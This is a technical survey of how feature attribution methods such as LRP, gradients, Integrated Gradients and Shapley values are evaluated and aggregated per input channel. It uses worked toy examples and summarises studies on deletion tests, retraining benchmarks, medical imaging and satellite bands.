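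| LRP-0 compared with | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients from the means | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

The bounded-input rule and LRP-0 have the same top three features, so their feature agreement is perfect, even though they rank each of the three differently. Feature agreement is a weak measure here because any two lists of three out of four features must share at least two. The same problem affects one of the main results of Krishna and colleagues. They compared the top five of seven features on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. It was higher than most of their other measures.

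"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. On the COMPAS dataset, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so much of the disagreement among the gradient methods probably arises because they measure different things, not because some are wrong.

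Disagreement was worse on news articles, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. This may explain some of the gap, though the methods themselves also differed. The study did not include LRP.

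Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

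Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong could have missed a real problem.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same six measures to study how to train models whose explanations agree. But methods can agree and all be misleading. For example, the gradient, gradient × input and LRP all mislead when a function is saturated.

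### A system with known equations

A better check is possible when the correct sensitivities are known from outside the network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, tiny differences in x or y can determine which lobe it enters. The group trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and the network explained 99.99% of the variance on test data.

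Because the equations are known, they could calculate how the true future state responds to a small change in the present one. They used these true slopes to build a reference for each family of methods:

- For the gradient, with its sign kept, the reference is the true slope.
- For gradient × input and LRP, it is the true slope times the present state.
- For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, it is the true slope averaged along a path from the mean state, times the distance from that state.

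The methods fell into these three groups when the researchers correlated their attributions over 500 states:

| Comparison | Correlation with signs | Correlation of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input with LRP-ε and LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input with z-plus | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Gradient group with the gradient × input and LRP group | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |

So sensitivity and LRP were almost unrelated here, even though the network was very accurate. The z-plus rule also gave different results from the other LRP rules. For the maps they plot, Higgs and colleagues applied z-plus in only one layer and LRP-ε in the others, so the gap might be wider if z-plus were used throughout. They warn that ignoring negative contributions, as z-plus does, can distort results in weather and climate, where opposing tendencies often balance.

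The references are not fully independent of the methods they test. The reference for gradient × input uses the same formula, with true slopes in place of learned ones. A close match therefore shows that the network learned the right slopes, but not that multiplying a slope by the state measures contribution well. For the plain gradient, any mismatch is the network's error, because backpropagation computes the network's slopes exactly.

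Higgs and colleagues also found that the forecasts were best in the stable lobes, where the attributions matched their references worst. Most attributions matched better near the crossing, although the forecasts there were worse. They explain that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network with the wrong slopes can still forecast well there, which makes an accurate prediction poor evidence that the network has learned the right relationships.

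### The deletion test

Photographs have no governing equations, so the usual test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the class score falls quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced this *deletion test* for colour images by extending an earlier test that flipped binary pixels. It starts with the original image x⁽⁰⁾ and replaces one region at a time, from most to least relevant, which gives images x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾ and so on. The result is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC):

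AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ from k = 0 to L of [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here f is the class score, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A large AOPC means the score fell early. An *insertion test* instead restores the highest-ranked regions to an empty image and measures how fast the score recovers.

We can run the deletion test on the example network by removing its four input values one by one. LRP-0 ranks them as red at pixel 2, green at pixel 1, red at pixel 1 and green at pixel 2. Setting them to zero in this order takes the score from 7 to 3, 3, 1 and 0. The falls from the original score are 0, 4, 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is 21/5 = 4.2. The table also shows what happens if we replace each value with its channel's mean instead:

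| Order of removal | AOPC, replacing with zero | AOPC, replacing with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Integrated Gradients from the means | 4.2 | 1.9 |

LRP-0 ties for first place when the replacement values are zeros, but ties for last when they are means. The method that wins with means also used them as its baseline. Like the attribution methods, the test always measures importance relative to some replacement.

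### LRP against saliency in 2015

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradient saliency, deconvolution and a random order. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene datasets, SUN397 and MIT Places. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the pixels in the highest-ranked regions with random values. After 100 steps, they had replaced 15.7% of each image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

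LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ. Gradient saliency did worse than the random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least in the early steps. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients are less reliable on SUN397 because its images lie outside the network's training data.

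The researchers, who include several of LRP's inventors, argue that the test does not favour LRP, because it does not use conservation. They also acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem, and this second point seems to me more important. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but the test replaces a whole region with random values. The saliency maps also dropped the signs, so a region with strong evidence against the class could rank near the top, whereas LRP ranks such regions last. Destroying such a region could raise the score.

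The result is therefore good evidence that LRP is better than gradient saliency at finding regions whose destruction lowers the score, but it isn't evidence that the gradients were wrong.

The group also used the heatmaps' compressibility as a sign of quality. LRP's heatmaps were the smallest, averaging 13 to 14 kilobytes as JPEGs, compared with 22 to 25 for gradient saliency. But a smooth heatmap compresses well even if it doesn't accurately describe the network.

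### Retraining after removal

The main objection to deletion tests is that a photograph with patches of noise or grey looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

Removing pixels from an image can lower a network's accuracy because the network was not trained on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still contained enough information for fairly accurate classification, and most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were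 unfamiliar to the first network.

*ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method, because the removed pixels held information the new network could not get from the remaining ones.

The idea was tested on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in this order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

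Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods on three sets of photographs. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. The two methods that did much better were SmoothGrad with squared gradients and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image. LRP was not tested.

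Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the network being tested is no longer the one the maps describe. Suppose that red and green carry the same information and the original network uses only red. A correct map ranks red first, but a network retrained without red can learn to use green, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs can hide an effect and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal. This can show when the last copy of the information is gone, but not which copy the original network used.

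### Better replacements, and a preference for blur

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed *ROAD* (Remove and Debias), which replaces removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours plus some noise, and does not retrain the network. With ROAD's replacement values, attribution methods ranked similarly with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD avoids most of the computation, but its agreement with retraining doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

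Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests reward blurry maps. They first compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore the network. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neighbouring pixels can make up for missing pixels that are scattered across the image, but not for a large missing block.

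They then smoothed real attribution maps, either with a Gaussian blur or by replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Both methods use only the map, so they can't add information about the network, but the Gaussian blur still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Among unprocessed maps, a measure of smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

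Song and colleagues also give a small example of how an uninformative map can score better in ROAR than an informative one. Each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label depends only on pixel 1. A perfect attribution method points to whichever pixel the model relies on. An altered method that always points to pixel 1 reveals nothing about the model, but it gets a better average result in ROAR because removing pixel 1 always destroys the information about the label.

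They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR results. Smoothness also matters for LRP, because several of its rules give smoother maps than gradients do. The 2015 comparison removed 9 × 9 regions for every method, which should reduce the advantage of smooth maps, though neighbouring regions could still merge into larger holes. Nobody in these studies measured how much of LRP's lead came from smoothness.

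### A network built by hand

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of missing ground truth by setting a network's weights by hand. Artificial images alone are not enough, because a network trained on them may ignore features that were meant to matter. In one experiment, a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only objects near the edges of the images, although the central objects were meant to matter too.

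Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It detects pixels of certain exact colours, counts them, and outputs the most common of those colours. Every pixel of those colours matters equally and the background doesn't matter, so they can compare each map with a known right answer. A method passed if its F₁ score was at least 0.5. This score combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covers.

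Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline of (0, 0, 0) but passed with the true background colour, which was only slightly lighter at (20, 20, 20) on a scale up to 255. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers counted only evidence in favour of the class.

They could also test the tests. They made a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when it meets an unfamiliar colour, as trained networks may do. They then compared the rankings from three removal tests with the ranking based on the right answer:

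| Test | Rank correlation, unpredictable network | Rank correlation, well-behaved network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N compares the attributions of groups of inputs with the effect of removing those groups. Unfamiliar colours made all three tests worse and made the insertion test useless. The deletion test reached only 0.61 even on the well-behaved network, so strange images cannot be the only cause of its low score.

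Zhang and colleagues present the setup as a way to catch bad methods rather than certify good ones. Their network follows a tidy procedure that few trained networks would learn, so a method that handles this network correctly may still fail on a real classifier.

### How the replacement changes the verdict

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four ways of removing patches of a medical image, using a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Three methods replaced the patches with an extreme dark value, an extreme light value or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth blocked the network's attention to the patches, which removed them from the calculation.

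The table gives the average area under the network's confidence curve during deletion, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Extreme dark | Lowest value | Extreme light | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
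| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the extreme dark value, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. All three methods clearly beat the random order when attention was blocked instead. The dark patches were so unusual that they lowered the network's confidence wherever they appeared, so even a good map could do little better than a random order.

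Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two under every replacement, and the gaps between them were well within the margin of error. The replacement had more effect on whether the methods seemed to work at all.

They found that such tests also make an unfair comparison between maps specific to one class and maps made from attention weights alone, which are not. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes, its result with attention blocked worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for plain attention maps. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from being given the class to explain. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the study covered one task and one network, so the exact figures may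 not hold for stronger models.

### Maps as a warning of errors

A map can pass a deletion test and still not help anyone decide whether to trust a prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a doctor could spot a false alarm by seeing that the network had relied on the wrong part of the image. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested 303,768 decisions by each, using X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

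The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. They tested whether this *enrichment* separated correct findings from false alarms, and compared it with the margin, which is how far the network's output was above its decision threshold.

These results are for their convolutional network with Grad-CAM. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used the network's confidence.

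| Test site | Enrichment | Margin | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Adding enrichment never improved the detector by a meaningful amount, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi it made the detector worse. At NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such findings were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of diseases at the two sites, since enrichment was close to chance within single diseases at both.

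Among the Hanoi findings, the margin was better than enrichment for filtering out false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it to 50.3%.

The maps may still have been faithful. Both networks' maps changed when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the weights. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and a faithful map will highlight that spot just as it would for a correct finding. The study tested Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP but not LRP or the plain gradient, and it reduced each map to one number. It did not test whether a radiologist who looks at the whole map might notice more.

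## From a pixel map to one score per input channel

The simplest channel score is the *signed sum*, which adds up all of one channel's entries in the table R(channel, row, column), so positive and negative entries can cancel. Other ways of combining the same entries measure different things and can give very different scores.

### Ways of combining the entries

In the example network, the LRP-0 scores for red are 0 at pixel 1 and 6 at pixel 2, and the scores for green are 2 and −1. The gradients are 0 and 2 for red, and 1 and −1 for green.

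| Combination | LRP-0, red | LRP-0, green | Gradient, red | Gradient, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absolute sum | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of positive entries | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest size | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 6 | 2.24 | 2 | 1.41 |

With LRP, the signed sum is a channel's net contribution to the class score. The absolute sum adds the entries' absolute values, so it measures how strongly the channel was involved, whether for or against the class. The sum of the positive entries measures only the evidence for the class. The largest absolute value shows whether the channel was important in any single place. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gives a few large entries more weight than many small ones.

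The mean ranks channels in the same order as the signed sum if all the channels have the same number of pixels, but satellite and telescope bands sometimes have different numbers. If two bands each have a total relevance of 12, but one covers the scene with 4 pixels and the other with 16, their means are 3 and 0.75.

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, faced the same choice when they summarised attributions over brain regions. They considered the maximum, since perhaps only a few neurons process the useful information, but chose the plain sum because a single outlier in a noisy recording could determine the maximum.

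*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) proposes the variance of the entries, which gives sparser maps than their mean absolute value. But variance would be a poor channel score, because a channel with a relevance of 3 at both pixels would have a variance of 0 despite contributing 6 points.

### Why relevance can be added and gradients cannot

LRP-0 divides the example network's score of 7 among four input values, so the totals of 6 for red and 1 for green also add up to 7. Any grouping that puts each input value in exactly one group preserves the total, because it only changes the order of the addition. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) calls adding relevance within groups *relevance pooling* and applies it to both LRP and Integrated Gradients. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains a network that diagnoses depression from videos,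 adds the relevance of the three colours at each pixel instead of adding across pixels for each colour. This leaves one number per pixel in each of 16 frames.

Different LRP rules can divide the same total differently between the channels. The z-plus rule gives red 4 and green 3. The channel scores also add up to less than the class score when biases or ε absorb relevance.

Raw gradients don't divide up a total in this way. If we double the brightness of the example image, the score doubles to 14, but every gradient stays the same. Gradients also depend on the units of the input. If we recorded red on a scale of 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 3 and adjusted the filter to match, the red gradient at pixel 2 would fall from 2 to 0.02, but the red relevance there would still be 6.

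The signed sum of a channel's gradients is the rate at which the score changes when every pixel in the channel brightens by the same small amount. For green this rate is 0, because the gain at pixel 1 offsets the loss at pixel 2. The absolute sum is the fastest possible change when each value can move up or down by the same small amount. Raising green by 0.1 at pixel 1 and lowering it by 0.1 at pixel 2 adds 0.2 to the score, which is 0.1 times green's absolute sum of 2. Red and green have the same absolute sum, although red contributes far more according to LRP-0.

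In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues counted this as a practical advantage of LRP, because summing relevance over a pixel's colour channels keeps the signs that a saliency map discards.

### Cancellation

Green's signed sum is 1 because it contributes 2 at pixel 1 and −1 at pixel 2. The absolute sum, 3, better reflects how active green was, but it still does not account for the cancellation within pixel 2, where the −1 combines 1 through filter B with −2 through filter A. Counting those two separately would raise green's absolute sum to 5.

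The absolute sum therefore depends on how finely we divide the calculation. If we merged the two pixels into one before taking absolute values, the absolute sum would be 1. The signed sum would be 1 in every case, so it is the safer choice for comparing maps with different resolutions.

Noise also inflates the absolute sum much more than the signed sum. Suppose a channel has 1,024 pixels whose relevances are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signed sum has a standard deviation of 32, while the absolute sum will be about 817. A large absolute sum may therefore reflect nothing but noise in the map, which is a concern with LRP-0 and plain gradients.

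But signed sums can fail too. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied AttnLRP to a transformer that analyses EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes. They combined relevance over time to get one score per electrode, and trained the network five times for each task and set-up. In one task the network detected heartbeats, which leave a trace in the EEG. The relevance fell mostly on the electrode nearest the heart, as it should. The pattern of absolute scores was stable between training runs, but its sign flipped. Averaging the signed scores over such runs could therefore make the most important electrode look irrelevant.

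Researchers differ on whether to keep the signs of attributions when combining them. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression, averages the absolute values of Integrated Gradients over time for each EEG channel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) keeps the signs when it adds up attributions for each node of a graph, because a score that is never negative doesn't show whether a node supports or opposes a class. Reporting both sums takes no extra work, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the map.

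A negative total doesn't necessarily mean that the network would do better without the channel. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to estimate the contrast of a picture from a scan of the viewer's brain. Their method takes the correlation between the estimated and true contrasts and divides it among the parts of the scan. The first visual area, V1, had a strongly positive total, while the next two, V2 and V3, had negative totals. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that the network uses V2 and V3 to correct estimates from V1 that would otherwise be too high. This is plausible, since green has the same role in filter A, but retraining the network without V2 and V3 would be a more direct test.

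Dividing each channel's score by the total converts the score to a share. Red's share is 6/7, or 86%, with signed sums and 6/9, or 67%, with absolute sums. Signed shares are hard to interpret when the scores have opposite signs. If one channel scores 10 and the other −9, their shares are 1,000% and −900%.

### Why ablation gives different scores

Ablation with a baseline of zero gave red a score of 4 and green a score of −1, while LRP-0 gave them 6 and 1. Both differences come from filter A, where the effect of each colour depends on the other.

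At pixel 2, LRP-0 splits filter A's contribution of 4 points into 6 for red and −2 for green. Removing red lowers the output by only 4 points, because green's negative effect disappears too. At pixel 1, green keeps filter A off, but LRP-0 gives green no relevance from filter A because the filter is off.

LRP breaks down the calculation that the network performed, whereas ablation compares that calculation with another in which different filters may be active. Neither result is wrong, but only ablation predicts what happens when a channel is removed.

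### LRP and ablation for sleep recordings

*Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (Ellis, Sendi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a convolutional network that identifies sleep stages. The network's three input channels are EEG, eye movements and muscle activity. The data consisted of 42,218 samples, each 30 seconds long, from 22 people with insomnia.

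For LRP, the researchers calculated each channel's share of the absolute relevance, using the z-plus rule and LRP-ε with a small and a large ε. For ablation, they replaced one channel at a time with either zeros or a 50 Hz wave with some random noise, and counted how many samples the network then classified differently. The noisy wave imitates interference from power lines. Electrodes often pick this up, so a network should have learned to ignore it, while a completely flat signal is unusual. The channels ranked in mostly the same order with both replacements, though the imitation interference often had a larger effect. The researchers also ablated channels in single samples and measured the change in the network's probability for its original choice.

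When the network was right, the methods mostly ranked the input channels the same way. EEG ranked first for wakefulness and for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Ablation and two of the three LRP settings ranked eye movements first for the lightest stage. For REM sleep, only LRP-ε with the small ε matched ablation's order of EEG, eye movements and muscle activity.

The methods agreed less when the network was wrong. For one type of confusion between light sleep and wakefulness, LRP generally gave eye movements more relevance than EEG, but ablation did not rank eye movements higher. Ellis and colleagues explain that ablation measures how sensitive the network is to losing a signal, while LRP estimates how much the network relied on that signal for a particular sample.

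During wakefulness, LRP also gave eye movements and muscle activity more importance relative to EEG than single-sample ablation did. With LRP-ε, the absolute sum may partly explain this difference, since it adds up noise that would otherwise cancel. It can't explain the difference with z-plus, which produced no negative relevance here.

The agreement is encouraging, but matching the order of three channels is an easy test, because two random rankings agree completely one time in six and one channel was dominant in most stages. The result for light sleep is also less reliable because the network recognised that stage poorly, with an F₁ score of about 40%.

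Scores for single samples also showed changes that were not visible in the overall ranking. For the first 20 minutes of one person's recording, eye movements mattered more than EEG while the person was awake, the reverse of the overall result. Later, muscle activity spiked and the network made a mistake. LRP linked the two more clearly than ablation did.

### Shapley values for whole channels

When we removed the colours one after the other, each colour's share of the score depended on the order. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a channel's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the channels to the baseline. If v(T) is the score when only the channels in the set T keep their real values, and C is the number of channels, then

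Shapley value of c = Σ over sets T without c of |T|! (C − |T| − 1)! / C! × [v(T with c) − v(T)]

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the channels in T come before c.

In the example network with a baseline of zero, red contributes 8 or 4 and green contributes −1 or 3, depending on the order. Their Shapley values are the averages of these contributions, 6 for red and 1 for green.

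The Shapley values always add up to the full score minus the baseline score, which is 7 here. The two colours together score 4 less than the sum of their separate scores, 8 and 3. Ablation subtracts this whole shortfall from each colour's separate score, giving 8 − 4 = 4 and 3 − 4 = −1. The Shapley value subtracts half of it from each, giving 8 − 2 = 6 and 3 − 2 = 1.

LRP-0 also gives 6 and 1, but only by coincidence. If red at pixel 1 were 0.5 instead of 1, LRP-0 would still give 6 and 1, while the Shapley values would be 5.5 and 1.5. The Shapley and Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the baseline. With the channel means as the baseline, the Shapley values are 1.5 for red and 0.5 for green, and Integrated Gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67.

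An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of channels. There are 4 sets for two colours, 512 for nine bands and 8,192 for thirteen, so researchers with many bands usually sample some of the orders in which channels can be added. Treating every pixel as a separate player would be infeasible, which is one reason to use whole channels.

Engel, Byler and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis Shrimp*, used Shapley values for a network that takes nine bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, and estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, which indicates how far away it is. A negative value means that the band lowered the estimate, which can be just as useful as raising it. They therefore also calculated a share for each band from the sizes of the Shapley values:

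share of a band = |its Shapley value| / Σ over all bands of |Shapley value|

They use the signed value to measure how a band changed the estimate, and the share to measure its importance relative to the others. For the example network, this share is 86% for red, compared with 67% from the absolute sum of LRP-0. The two differ because the Shapley value treats green as one unit, so green's positive and negative effects cancel before the absolute value is taken. Two studies that report "absolute shares" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

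Engel and colleagues also used a baseline other than zero. In each band, they located the galaxy with source-detection software, cut it out, and filled the hole with noise that resembled the surrounding sky. This left the other objects and the background in place, so the Shapley value measures the effect of the galaxy's light in that band. Removing only the galaxy seems a more sensible way to represent a missing band than blanking all of it, although they left a rigorous evaluation of the procedure to future work.

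### What one number per channel hides

A single score per channel doesn't show where the channel mattered, and it can also hide whether the channel mattered at all. A signed sum could be zero because the network ignored the band, or because the band added 50 points in a forest and removed 50 over a lake. The sum of absolute values distinguishes these cases but doesn't show where either effect occurred.

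A single score per channel also doesn't show how that channel's effect depends on the others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives an example from a model of mortality risk fitted to data from 14,407 people. The score for a person's age combines the effect of age itself with an effect that depends on sex. At age 60, the model predicts a much higher risk for men than for women. The score for age alone doesn't show why two people of the same age receive different scores, but scores for pairs of inputs do.

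*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) explains the similarity a network computes between two images by scoring every pair of inputs, one from each image. Two photographs with 3,072 values each would need more than nine million scores, so the paper adds them up over groups of inputs. This preserves the total but again hides the scores of individual pairs.

### Spectral-Spatial Interpretation

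Ma and colleagues designed Spectral-Spatial Interpretation (SSI) to preserve location by calculating Shapley values for the channels at one position at a time. They divide the image into a grid of cells and leave everything outside the chosen cell g unchanged. For a set T of channels, they define

w(T) = score with only the channels in T kept at g − score with all channels at g replaced by the baseline

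The attribution of channel c at cell g is then the Shapley value of c, with w in place of v:

Φ(g, c) = Σ over sets T without c of |T|! (C − |T| − 1)! / C! × [w(T with c) − w(T)]

At pixel 1 of the example network, with a baseline of zero, red alone adds 2 points through filter A, green alone adds 2 through filter B, and both together also add 2. Each colour adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each has an average score of 1. At pixel 2, red alone adds 6, green alone adds 1 and both together add 5. Red adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its score is 5. Green adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.

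| | Pixel 1, red | Pixel 1, green | Pixel 2, red | Pixel 2, green | Red total | Green total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
| SSI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

SSI and LRP-0 give the same total for each colour, even though all four entries differ. At pixel 1, SSI gives red a positive score because red would have switched filter A on if green had been missing, whereas LRP-0 gives red a score of zero because the filter was off.

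SSI's scores for the channels at a position add up to exactly the drop in the class score when we replace that whole position by the baseline. In the example, these drops are 2 for pixel 1 and 5 for pixel 2. They add up to 7 because the pixels don't interact in this network, but in general the drops need not add up to the class score. Ma and colleagues give the example of a score that is 1 when two positions are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either position lowers the score by 1, so the drops add up to 2. They prove that no attribution method can guarantee for every possible model both that the scores at each position add up to its drop and that all the scores together add up to the class score.

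The opposite case, where either of two positions is enough for a score of 1, may be more troublesome. Removing one position changes nothing, so the channel scores at each position add up to 0. A band that provides the same evidence in several places can therefore have a low SSI total even when the network depends on it. These totals are useful for ranking bands but are not shares of the score.

Ma and colleagues tested SSI on photographs of birds, on 13-band satellite images of land use from the EuroSAT dataset, and on six-band images of burn scars. For the satellite images they used 8 × 8 grids, which gives 832 scores per EuroSAT image. Their main test, a deletion test, removes one band in one cell at a time and measures the area under the class-score curve, where smaller is better.

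KernelSHAP treats every band in every cell as a separate feature. RISE estimates a heatmap by covering random parts of the image, and the researchers multiplied this heatmap by a single channel profile. They also reduced SSI's own scores to the closest map that can be written as one heatmap times one channel profile.

| Method | EuroSAT, mean baseline | Burn scars, mean baseline | Burn scars, zero baseline |
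|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.1397 | 0.1545 | 0.1203 |
| SSI reduced to heatmap × profile | 0.1682 | 0.1657 | 0.1175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2097 | 0.2160 | 0.1785 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.2434 | 0.2096 | 0.1555 |
| RISE heatmap × profile | 0.2130 | 0.2888 | 0.1971 |

SSI clearly beat the other methods, but the test resembles SSI's own procedure. SSI removes channels from one cell of an otherwise intact image and measures the effect, and the test begins with the same kind of removal. The group's additional test with ROAD, which fills gaps using neighbouring values, is more independent. In that test, SSI still did best of nine methods on burn scars, scoring 0.114 compared with 0.132 for Integrated Gradients, though the relative gap was about half as large as in the main test.

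The evidence that a heatmap and one channel profile are insufficient is weaker. On burn scars with a zero baseline, the reduced version of SSI did as well as the full one (0.1175 and 0.1203, a difference well within the margin of error). RISE is a useful check because its map already has the reduced form, so the reduction should leave its result unchanged. Yet its area moved from 0.213 to 0.197 on EuroSAT and from 0.197 to 0.223 on burn scars with a zero baseline. The test itself can apparently produce differences of that size, and SSI's gap of 0.028 on EuroSAT is only slightly larger.

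Adding each method's scores over all the cells also gives a ranking of whole bands. When entire bands were removed from EuroSAT images in this order, SSI had an area of 0.104, compared with 0.135 for KernelSHAP and 0.143 for Integrated Gradients.

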